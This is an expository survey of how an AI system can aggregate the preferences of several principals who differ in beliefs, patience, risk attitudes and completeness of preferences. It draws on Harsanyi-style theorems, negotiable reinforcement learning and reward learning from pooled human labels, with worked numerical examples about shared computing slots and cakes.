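Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind. They tested it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time. The grid had two kinds of goal. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that one move in five would take the agent to a neighbouring square it hadn't aimed for.

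The researchers computed a policy and first ran it on ice that wasn't slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2. The first principal had been certain that each move would succeed, while the second had given it a probability of 0.8, so eight successes in a row cut the second principal's relative weight to about a sixth of its initial value. At the ninth frame, the agent turned and went to goal 1.

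They then ran the same policy on slippery ice. The first move failed. The first principal had assigned that outcome a probability of zero, so her weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored her influence, because any number times zero is zero. A system like this should not let principals claim certainty, because a single outcome they had ruled out would permanently remove their influence.

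To estimate when the losing principal would realise what was happening, Desai and colleagues simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from each position along the two routes, under that principal's beliefs. On the firm ice, the second principal would have remained optimistic until the agent turned at frame 9, after which her expected reward fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the first principal would have known after one move that the agent would never reach her goal. They note that principals in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

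NIPS 2018 accepted the paper and published the reviews. One reviewer called the work "conceptually genius" but doubted that it was practical. Another wanted more experiments, especially ones where the agent can't see its full situation, since the theory is about partial observation and the agent on the lake always knew where it was. A third argued that this wasn't reinforcement learning, because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has and doesn't learn from rewards. These are fair criticisms of the experiment, which only confirms that the software follows a theorem that had already been proved.

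### Whose beliefs, and how does the system know them?

A more serious difficulty is that the system needs each principal's probabilities for everything it might observe. Two reviewers doubted that people could state these probabilities precisely enough, and one added that they might not want to. Critch thinks a system will probably have to learn its principals' beliefs, as it has to learn their utilities. He lists incentives to misreport beliefs or utilities as an open problem.

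A principal can gain by submitting a model she doesn't believe, although one reviewer suggested that she couldn't because the rule rewards accurate predictions. Suppose Alice is still 90 per cent sure the cake is red but tells the robot that she considers both colours equally likely, while Bob reports honestly. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.5 and his is 0.1, so she gets all of it, as before. If it is green, his weight is 0.9 but hers is still 0.5. The weighted sum is then 28 for sharing and 27 for giving Bob the whole cake, so they share it. Given her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18 given his, which is less than if they had never bet.

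Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the robot. Each knows what the other thinks, each knows that the other knows it, and so on, and neither wants to change their mind. Without this assumption, a principal can gain weight for the wrong reason. If Bob has visited the bakery, Alice should treat his forecast as information and adjust her own towards it instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that she might offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for what he knows.

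Critch later argued that people hardly ever meet this condition. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described two people who narrow a dispute about privacy from AI systems to a prediction about whether people without a certain kind of privacy will end up distressed. They may still mean different things by "distressed". In his experience, people who keep talking about a persistent disagreement always find some confusion, or some fact that only one of them knew. If he is right, the weights will often shift because of misunderstandings that a longer conversation would have cleared up.

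### When the loser wants to leave

After the robot has seen a green cake, Alice would like to renegotiate, but she has nothing to offer Bob, who is about to get everything. Her only leverage is to stop the robot, which the co-owner of a shared system can often do. If Bob had expected her to stop it, he wouldn't have valued the bet at 27. Critch and Russell accept this limitation and say such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. They also leave for later work the realistic case in which principals keep some control over the system after they have built it.

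A minimum weight for each principal would make the arrangement easier to keep. If Alice and Bob each always had at least 0.35 of the total weight, the robot would value giving the winner the whole cake at 0.65 × 30 = 19.5, so it would divide the cake between them. Each would lose 7 by their own forecast, but would gain 5 if the colours are equally likely.

The recursion doesn't use the robot's own beliefs. Suppose the robot knows that the bakery makes equal numbers of red and green cakes. A Pareto-optimal policy still has to settle the bet, even though the robot can calculate that both owners would do better to share. Pitis suggests reconciling beliefs first, so the robot should tell the owners about the bakery before they choose a policy. If they believe it, their forecasts agree, the weights no longer change, and the robot can share the cake without overruling anyone.

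Critch doesn't recommend the rule, and told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things". He values Pareto optimality because it makes the parties less likely to walk away from a shared system. But a plan can attract people because they are mistaken about how it will turn out for them. The worst consequence he could imagine for his work was that somebody would simply run the formula, and people with false beliefs would eagerly sign up and lose almost all their influence. He sees a trade-off between getting people to cooperate and treating them fairly, and says he doesn't know how to balance the two.

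One reviewer had a similar worry and expected people to often choose a fair policy over a Pareto-optimal one that favoured the other side. This seems right for an office assistant. Ana and Ben are unlikely to build separate schedulers just because their shared one doesn't let them bet, so they would gain little from betting, and the one who forecasts worse could lose the slot for months.

### Principals who discount differently

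Weights can also shift when all the principals agree about the facts, if some are more patient than others. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which someone multiplies the value of a reward for each step she has to wait for it. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its value. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied economies whose members differ in their beliefs and discount factors. They showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, these two things alone determine whether each member survives in the long run or vanishes, meaning that the member's consumption shrinks toward zero.

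Pitis uses an example about work and play to show how differing patience causes trouble for a single agent. At each step the agent either works or plays. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working gives 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The two objectives could equally belong to two principals. If the agent adds up the discounted values of both objectives, the possible plans compare as follows.

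| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It puts off work every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

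Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the principals satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and may have any discount factors, then no system whose preferences depend only on the current state can satisfy those axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency while giving every principal some influence. Dynamic consistency means that what the system wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow.

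The reason is close to Mongin's for differing beliefs. By Harsanyi's theorem, the system's value is a weighted sum of the principals' values, with the same weights in every state. Suppose the future improves by one unit for the first principal and stays the same for the second. Discounting that unit at her own factor and then applying her weight gives *w*₁*γ*₁. Applying her weight first and then discounting at the system's factor gives *w*₁*γ*. The two must be equal, so *γ* = *γ*₁. The same argument for the second principal gives *γ* = *γ*₂, which is impossible if their factors differ.

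The remedy also resembles Critch and Russell's. The system stores a weight for each principal and multiplies it by her discount factor at every step. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one step play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. A system that stored its complete history could do the same, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis's method needs only one extra number for each objective.

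If principals differ in both beliefs and patience, each step multiplies a principal's weight by her discount factor and by the probability she gave to the latest observation. Over the twenty evenings, Ana's forecasts reduced her relative weight by about 13 per cent each evening. If Ben's discount factor were 13 per cent lower than hers, her relative weight would stay about the same.

### Keeping to the plan or starting afresh

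The remedy gives the first moment a great deal of influence over later decisions. Play's weight relative to work's is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 at each step, so after ten steps it is less than 0.3 per cent of what it was. An impatient person may well object that she cares about today as much as ever, yet the system is still following a calculation made long ago. Pitis shares the concern and argues that one generation shouldn't have to carry out the preferences of its ancestors.

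Yet a system that treats everyone the same way every day will change its plans. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, showed that adding up utilities biases a group towards the present when its members share a stream of consumption. With equal weights on people whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 0.7 of one today, so the group loses 30 per cent by waiting. Between tomorrow and the day after, it loses only 24 per cent, because the impatient person cares less about both dates and so affects the comparison less. The group will therefore plan to be more patient tomorrow than it is today, then change its plan when tomorrow comes. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states more generally that any difference in time preference makes every Pareto-efficient method inconsistent over time unless one person dictates. Pitis's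 method avoids this inconsistency by letting the weights change with the date, so the system keeps to its plan but no longer applies the same rule each day.

Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to act as "social planners" for others. Three quarters showed a bias towards the present, and less than 2 per cent were consistent over time. A system that learned from choices like these how to balance patient and impatient people would probably learn the same bias.

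Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the system averages the weight it has carried forward with a fresh one, giving the old weight a share *η*. When *η* is 1, the system follows the original plan forever, and when *η* is 0, it starts again at every step. He tested this on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play over constant play. With *η* at 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its initial preferences. With *η* at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.11. With *η* at 0, the value is 2.64. A moderate amount of forgetting therefore loses little of the original plan's value, because the initial preferences discount the distant future.

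The system could also impose a single discount factor on everyone, just as it can impose its own probabilities. Pitis leaves open whether any such factor could count as objective. Imposing a discount factor is harder to defend than imposing probabilities, because events can show that Ben was wrong about the maintenance but not that he was wrong to be impatient.

### Computing the best plan

In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate the plan that maximizes the sum of the principals' discounted rewards when their discount factors differ. The method also covers unequal weights, because one can multiply each principal's rewards by her weight beforehand.

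In one example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once, at a cost of $1 million each in that year, and then earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Wait two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
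| Wait three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never renovate | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to renovate at once and Bob never wants to. The best joint plan is to wait two years, which serves Bob while he still cares and Alice afterwards. A manager without a memory can't follow this plan, because the hotel looks the same in each of the first three years. The manager could instead renovate with a probability of one quarter each year, but that gives a total of only 13.67.

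The general solution has the same form. Late enough in any plan, the impatient principals' stakes have shrunk so much that the system should do whatever is best for the most patient one, and use the others' preferences only to break ties. The algorithm first finds this long-run policy, then calculates how much each principal would gain or lose from every possible departure from it, and how quickly those amounts shrink. This gives a date after which no departure is worthwhile. Working backwards from that date, the algorithm calculates the best action for each state at each earlier step. The resulting plan never needs to randomise. The system has to remember only how many steps have passed because, with constant discount factors, Pitis's weights depend only on the date.

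Bahmani and colleagues prove that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the problem's size, as long as no two discount factors are too close together. When factors are nearly equal, the more patient principal's advantage builds up very slowly. In one of their examples, the algorithm must plan 762 steps ahead for factors of 10/19 and 11/21, and 120,324 steps ahead for factors of 100/199 and 101/201. Discount factors that people state to two decimal places won't usually cause this problem.

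Restricting the system to rules without memory makes the calculation harder and the result worse. The researchers prove that finding the best such rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is true even with two principals who receive identical rewards and differ only in patience.

The algorithm ran quickly on an ordinary desktop computer. On randomly generated problems with two principals, its running time grew in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. With 30 states, it took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and less than 0.02 seconds when the ratio was 4. The researchers also tested problems with up to 101 principals and others with 100,000 states. In the 100,000-state problems, solving each principal's own problem first took most of the time.

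The hotel's owners still have to stick to the plan. If the manager repeats the calculation from scratch every year, the answer is always to wait two more years, and the hotel never gets its renovation. The total is then 13.50 instead of 14.11, but Bob gets 4.50 instead of 4.22, so he has a reason to ask for a new calculation each year.

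## Principals whose preferences do not fit expected utility

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that Ana and Ben each satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Real people often make choices that violate independence, and they often can't compare two options, which violates completeness.

### An hour for certain

The best-known violations of independence follow a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) gives an example with small numbers. Here the numbers are hours of computing time for Ana, and two tosses of a fair coin determine how many she gets.

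| Option | Heads, then heads | Heads, then tails | Tails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Ana prefers A to B, because A guarantees her an hour. She also prefers D to C, because she may well get nothing with either and would rather have a chance at five hours.

Within each pair, the options differ only if the first toss lands heads. In that case, Ana gets either one hour for certain or an even chance of five. Independence therefore requires her to choose the certain hour both times or the gamble both times. No vNM utility function fits her choices. If zero hours are worth 0 and five hours are worth 1, her first choice implies that one hour is worth more than 0.5, and her second implies that it is worth less.

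McCarthy and his co-authors use rank-dependent utility, a popular alternative to expected utility that fits these preferences. In their example, an hour is worth 1 and five hours are worth 5, but Ana squares her chance of getting at least a given amount. Under B, she has a 75% chance of at least one hour, which counts as 0.5625, and a 25% chance of four more, which counts as 0.0625. B therefore scores 0.5625 + 4 × 0.0625 = 0.81. A scores 1, C scores 0.25 and D scores 0.31.

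Now suppose the hours are on a machine that Ben never uses, so he is indifferent between all four options. Strict Pareto then requires the assistant to share Ana's preferences for A over B and D over C, which no expected utility maximiser can have. This contradiction arises from Ana's preferences alone, whereas Mongin's requires two people with different beliefs.

### Giving up independence is not enough

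Once Ben can use the computer too, the assistant cannot satisfy statewise dominance even if it stops maximising expected utility. Statewise dominance is a much weaker condition than expected utility maximisation, and it also ruled out Diamond's preference for the coin toss.

Suppose Ben gets one hour under C and D if the first toss lands tails, and nothing under A and B. His prospects are the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so strict Pareto still requires the assistant to follow Ana's preferences on both pairs. Suppose also that the assistant considers an hour for Ana and an hour for Ben equally good. Then A and C have equally good outcomes however the coin lands, and so do B and D. By statewise dominance, with continuity, the assistant must be indifferent between A and C and between B and D. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, because it prefers A to B, is indifferent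 between B and D, prefers D to C, and is indifferent between C and A.

Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin (2004), in *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, examine what is possible when ex ante and ex post Pareto both hold and nobody has to maximise expected utility. If people may have different probabilities, they again find impossibility results. If everyone has the same probabilities, some preferences that do not fit expected utility are possible, including some versions of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. In that case, the system must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, possibly after transforming each utility.

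Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, credits Blackorby and his co-authors with the idea behind results of this kind. Pareto lets the assistant evaluate each person separately, and dominance lets it evaluate each state separately. Together they require it to add up values over people and states. A person can then treat a 25% chance as if it were 20% or 30%, but the weight she gives a state can't depend on what happens in the other states. Ana doesn't meet this condition, because she gives a state more weight when it brings the worst result.

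Zuber's own theorem is about people who obey independence when they know the probabilities but are cautious when they don't. For example, Ana and Ben might both judge a plan by its lowest expected utility over the same range of forecasts for the maintenance work. If each cares about something the other is indifferent to, an assistant with preferences of this general type can satisfy strict Pareto only if everyone maximises expected utility with the same probabilities, so it can't do so for Ana and Ben. Zuber notes that weak Pareto would avoid the impossibility, but again it might leave one person to decide everything.

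Dominance can replace much of what independence contributed to Harsanyi's argument. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) uses it to derive a generalised form of his sum without assuming expected utility theory.

### One ranking of prospects for everyone

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas keep a different part of Harsanyi's theory. They assume that one shared ranking measures how good any prospect is for any person, whoever faces it. This ranking doesn't have to satisfy independence, continuity or completeness. They then impose three conditions on the system:

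- If each person has the same prospects under two lotteries, the system is indifferent between them.
- If two lotteries give everyone the same prospects and guarantee that everyone ends up equally well off, the system follows the shared ranking.
- Swapping people's positions in one branch of a lottery makes it neither better nor worse.

The system must then rank lotteries by their average prospect,

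*p*(*L*) = (*P*₁(*L*) + … + *P*ₙ(*L*)) / *n*,

where *P*ᵢ(*L*) is what lottery *L* offers person *i*. This is the prospect that Harsanyi's impartial observer imagines facing. If the shared ranking uses expected utility, the result is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights.

If Ana and Ben both square their chances, the average prospect under both A and C is a 50% chance of an hour, which scores 0.25. Under B and D, it is a 12.5% chance of five hours and a 25% chance of one, which scores 0.20. The assistant's ranking is no longer circular, but it violates strict Pareto because it puts C above D, while Ana prefers D and Ben is indifferent. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, if their conditions hold for groups of every size, giving up independence always means giving up a corresponding Pareto condition.

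The method also turns caution about risk into concern for the worse off. In the original slot example, giving the slot to Ana scores 0.25 and the split scores 0.4, so the assistant splits. Ana and Ben would also prefer the split, because a coin toss for the slot is now worth only 0.25 to each of them.

But the same rule can reject a gamble even when every possible outcome is acceptable under that rule. Suppose two people both start at 0. Moving them to −1 and 3 scores 0, and so does moving them to −2 and 6. An even chance of these two changes scores −0.25, which is worse than leaving both people at 0.

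The shared ranking is a strong assumption. McCarthy et al. suggest that it could represent idealised preferences, objective facts about welfare, or the judgement of whoever is deciding. An office assistant would usually have to rely on the last, because Ana may be cautious and Ben may enjoy a gamble.

### Respecting or correcting attitudes to risk

The assistant can respect Ana's attitude by adding her rank-dependent score to Ben's expected utility. When Ben may get the hour on tails, A totals 1, B 0.81, C 0.75 and D 0.81. This rule satisfies strict Pareto, but it ranks A above C even though their outcomes are equally good however the coin lands.

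The assistant also has to decide when to ask Ana. Before the first toss, she prefers A to B. If the toss lands heads, she must choose between a certain hour, worth 1, and an even chance of five hours, worth 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so she now prefers the gamble. If the assistant asks her again at this point, it will in effect give her B, which she had rejected.

Or the assistant can correct Ana. It could start by pointing out that her two choices differ only in what happens after tails, and she might change one of them. If she doesn't, any vNM utility function it assigns to her will contradict one of her choices. Overriding her attitude to risk is harder to justify than overriding her forecast, because the assistant can't use any maintenance log to show that she is wrong to value certainty.

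Describing the outcomes more fully may also remove the conflict, as it did when Ben minded being passed over. If getting nothing hurts more after turning down a guaranteed hour, then getting nothing under B is a worse outcome than getting nothing under D.

When a choice affects only Ana, the assistant has good reason to drop the axiom and do as she asks. The choice is harder when the assistant has to trade her gains against Ben's, because it must then decide whether her dislike of uncertainty should give her a larger share.

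### People who cannot compare two options

Suppose Ana and Ben satisfy independence but don't know how long their jobs will spend loading data. Each values a whole slot at 1 and no slot at 0, but can only narrow the value of half a slot to between 0.4 and 0.6. We can represent each of them by a set of utility functions, one for every value in that range. Ana considers one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in her set. She prefers a whole slot to half a slot, but she can't compare half a slot with a fair coin toss for a whole one, which is worth 0.5. Her set works like the ranges of probabilities in Bewley preferences, except that she is unsure about values.

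Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's theorem to such people. They assume that if every principal considers *L* at least as good as *M*, the system does too. Under a technical condition that holds here, this is equivalent to a requirement on the system's own set. Each function *u*₀ in it must have the form

*u*₀ = *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

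where *u*ᵢ comes from principal *i*'s set and no weight is negative.

With equal weights, the extreme values for half a slot give these combinations:

| Half a slot for Ana | Half a slot for Ben | Total for the split | Total for the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |

The theorem doesn't require the assistant to use every row. It could use only the first row and rank the toss above the split, or only the last row and rank the split above the toss. Either choice satisfies the Pareto condition, although neither Ana nor Ben can compare the two options.

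The weights can also depend on the functions. The assistant could give Ana three quarters of the weight when it uses one of Ben's functions and a quarter when it uses another. Danan and colleagues know of a further condition that would prevent this, but it also forces the assistant to use every combination of functions. They leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

Pareto indifference alone is weaker still. It allows a system to give one of Ana's utility functions a positive weight and another a negative weight. For example, doubling the function that assigns 0.4 to half a slot and subtracting the one that assigns it 0.6 gives half a slot a value of 0.2, even though Ana is certain it is worth at least 0.4.

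### Respecting shared indecision

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, take a condition from their work on beliefs and apply it to doubts about values. Under this condition, called Pareto*, the system may consider one lottery at least as good as another only if some principal does. Neither Ana nor Ben considers either the toss or the split at least as good as the other, so the assistant has to leave the two unranked.

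Kurata and Nakamura's theorem assumes that at least one pair of outcomes has the same strict order under every function of every principal. The example meets this assumption because the split is always better than leaving the slot unused. Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every combination of the principals' functions, the system's set contains some weighted sum of that combination. The assistant must therefore use all four rows of the table and everything between them, though it may weight each combination differently. Danan and his co-authors instead require every function in the system's set to come from some combination.

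One direction of the proof is short. If nobody considers *L* at least as good as *M*, each person has some function that ranks *M* above *L*. One of the system's functions is a weighted sum of these, so it also ranks *M* above *L*. The system therefore doesn't consider *L* at least as good as *M*.

Pareto* also matters when only one person is undecided. Suppose Ben becomes certain that half a slot is worth 0.4, so he prefers the toss, while Ana still can't choose. An assistant that gives Ana three times Ben's weight and values her half slot at 0.6 scores the split at 3 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.2 and the toss at 2. The ordinary Pareto condition allows the assistant to prefer the split, though neither person does. Pareto* rules this out because the assistant must also use a combination that values both half slots at 0.4, and there the toss scores higher.

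If Ana and Ben work on the same job and have the same set of functions, the two Pareto conditions together require the assistant to use that whole set, apart from changes of scale. The ordinary condition alone would let it use only one of the functions.

Respecting indecision can conflict with treating people alike, as an example from McCarthy et al. shows. Suppose the assistant can give Ana a fast morning slot and Ben a longer night slot, or the reverse. The morning slot is worth 1 and the night slot is worth somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2, and neither Ana nor Ben can compare them. An impartial assistant should be indifferent between the two plans, since they differ only in who gets which slot. But neither person considers either plan at least as good as the other, so indifference violates Pareto*.

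The conflict arises because the assistant must consider cases where the night slot is worth 0.8 to Ana and 1.2 to Ben. McCarthy and his co-authors use one shared set of functions and apply one function at a time to everyone. The night slot is then worth the same amount, *t*, to both Ana and Ben, so both plans total 1 + *t* and the assistant is indifferent. This method is better when the doubt is about a common fact, such as how fast the computer will be at night, but it ignores possibilities that matter when Ana's and Ben's doubts are unrelated.

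### When the assistant is the one in doubt

Danan and his co-authors note that people may have complete preferences that an observer can only partly identify. Ana may know that half a slot is worth 0.45 to her, but the assistant has only seen her keep half a slot when offered a 40% chance of the whole, and give it up for a 60% chance. From these choices, the assistant can infer that her value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It can then use the set of utility functions it hasn't ruled out, much as it would if she were undecided.

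If everyone's set includes their true function and every function in every set favours an option, the assistant can conclude that everyone prefers it. When the functions favour different options, the assistant can ask people what they prefer. If Ana and Ben each say they would take an even chance of the whole slot over half of it, their values for half the slot are at most 0.5, and the toss is at least as good as the split under every remaining combination of functions. Asking helps much less if they are themselves undecided, because they have no answer to give.

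Until it asks, the assistant can rank fewer options. With equal weights and half a slot worth exactly 0.4 to each person, it could rank all six pairs in the original slot example, counting ties. With the full range of values, it can't compare the split with any of the other three options. The ex ante Pareto condition also applies less often. When half a slot was worth 0.4, any coin that gave Ana between a 40% and a 60% chance was better than the split. With the full range, a coin would have to give each person at least a 60% chance to be better than the split, which is impossible.

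Adding more people doesn't narrow the range. If a hundred users each value half a slot at somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, Pareto* still requires the assistant to consider the cases where all of them are at 0.4 and where all are at 0.6. Both cases are extremely unlikely if the assistant's errors about different users are unrelated. The assistant could take this into account if it assigned a probability to each possible function. After fixing a common scale, it could then average the functions and rank every option. That ranking would be only as reliable as the probabilities, and it would hide how little the assistant knows about each user.

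The assistant has to allocate tonight's slot somehow. Danan et al.'s theorem allows it to choose one combination of functions and act on that. It can also report that it doesn't know whether Ana and Ben would prefer the toss or the split, and use a separate rule for tonight, such as taking turns.

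## What preference data reveal about attitudes to risk

Choices between gambles, unlike choices between sure outcomes, can narrow down Ana's utility for half a slot. Her choices between sure outcomes show that she prefers a whole slot to half and half to nothing, but any utility between 0 and 1 for half a slot, such as 0.4 or 0.6, fits those choices equally well.

Suppose a model learns Ana's and Ben's rankings of sure outcomes perfectly but assigns half a slot a value of 0.6 for each of them. The split then totals 1.2 and the coin toss 1, so the model ranks the split higher, although Ana and Ben both prefer the toss. More data on choices between sure outcomes wouldn't help, because the model already predicts all of those choices correctly.

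*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes such gaps in general terms. It groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, however much was collected. The data are good enough for a task if every function in a group gives the same answer to it. Here, the functions with 0.4 and 0.6 are in the same group, and they give the same answer about which sure outcome is best for Ana but different answers about the coin toss.

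The same gap affects language models. A language model can answer one prompt in several ways, so choosing between two versions of a model means choosing between lotteries over responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that if a training method learns only which of two responses is better, it can't always find the best available model. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one prompt. Two developers might agree about the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical labels, so the method would pick the same model for both, and one developer would get the model they consider worse.

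### From choice frequencies to a scale

Reward models assign numbers anyway, and most of them rely on the Bradley–Terry model to do so. In this model, the chance that someone chooses *a* over *b* depends on the difference between their rewards:

*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training fits the rewards to make the observed choices as likely as possible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that these rewards are unique only if the reward of some reference option is already known. Otherwise, adding the same number to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged.

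The scale comes from how consistently people choose. Suppose that, over many trials, Ana chooses half a slot over nothing 95% of the time and a whole slot over half 88% of the time. The model then puts half a slot 2.94 above nothing and a whole slot 1.99 above half. If nothing is worth 0 and a whole slot is worth 1, half a slot is worth 0.60. But Ana may still prefer a coin toss between a whole slot and nothing to a guaranteed half slot, because she might choose half a slot over nothing so consistently only because that comparison is easy, which has no bearing on the gambles she would accept.

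Treating these rewards as vNM utilities therefore requires also assuming that people's choice frequencies depend on differences in vNM utility. Part of the Bradley–Terry model can be tested without gambles. For example, Ana's rewards imply that she will choose a whole slot over nothing 99.3% of the time. Even if she does, her vNM utility could be any increasing function of the reward. Raising the rescaled reward to the power 1.8 turns 0.6 into about 0.4 without changing any choice between sure outcomes.

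Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies even measure how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, so nobody observes how often people would choose one over the other.

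### Pooling many people's labels

Developers usually pool many people's labels and fit one reward model to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if all pairs of options are equally likely to be compared, the fitted rewards rank the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the chance that a random labeler prefers it to a random alternative.

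Suppose half the labelers share Ana's preferences and half share Ben's. They make no mistakes, and choose at random when they are indifferent.

| Option | Chance of winning against each of the other two | Chance of winning against an unused slot | Borda count without the unused slot | Borda count with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the slot to Ana | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Give the slot to Ben | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
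| Split the slot | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the labelers compare only these three options, all three tie. If they also compare each one with leaving the slot unused, the split comes first, because everyone prefers the split to an unused slot, whereas Ben doesn't care whether Ana gets the slot or nobody does. The expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for the first two options, so the toss now ranks below the split too.

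The ranking can also change with how often each option appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, but the first overtakes it if the third response's share of the alternatives rises from 2% to 4%. This happens even with unlimited data, and it also affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

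Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys to see how often changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking. It could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half the affected cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability from some alternatives to others was enough.

Pooling does less harm when people's tastes vary in the same way for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each option's deviations from its average utility are independent and follow the same distribution, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility, under a mild further condition. The two rankings can differ when a minority cares unusually strongly about one option. In their example, an assistant for college applicants learns to say less about a grant for low-income students,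 because most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer to read about something else.

No learning method can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. If Ana gains 10 from one option and Ben gains 1 from another, their labels are the same as if she gained 1 and he gained 10. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that such data may not even reveal how many people rank an option first. Suppose half the labelers rank the split first, the slot going to Ana second, and the slot going to Ben last, while the other half have the opposite ranking. Every comparison comes out even, as it did for Ana's and Ben's groups, where nobody ranked the split first. Comparisons do limit these shares, since an option that loses to some rival 70% of the time can be the first choice of at most 30% of people.

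### How disagreement changes the rewards

Disagreement between labelers also makes differences in reward look smaller than they are. Suppose option *a* is better than *b* by 2 for Ana and by 0 for Ben, an average of 1. Ana chooses *a* 88% of the time and Ben 50%, so *a* wins 69% of the pooled comparisons. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives a difference of 0.80. If the differences are 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but *a* wins only 61% of the time and the fitted difference is 0.45.

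Shirali and colleagues approximate the effect as

*P*(*a* over *b*) ≈ σ(*m*) + ½σ″(*m*)*V*,

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and σ″ its second derivative, *m* is the average difference in reward, and *V* is the variance of that difference between people. When *m* is positive, σ″ is negative, so a larger variance pulls the result towards 50%. Ordinary training leaves out this second term.

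Standard estimators can't recover *V* from anonymous labels, but they can if the dataset shows which labels came from the same person. When people differ, one person's two answers to the same question agree more often than answers from two different people. In the first example, the researchers' formula gives *V* = 0.94, close to the true value of 1.

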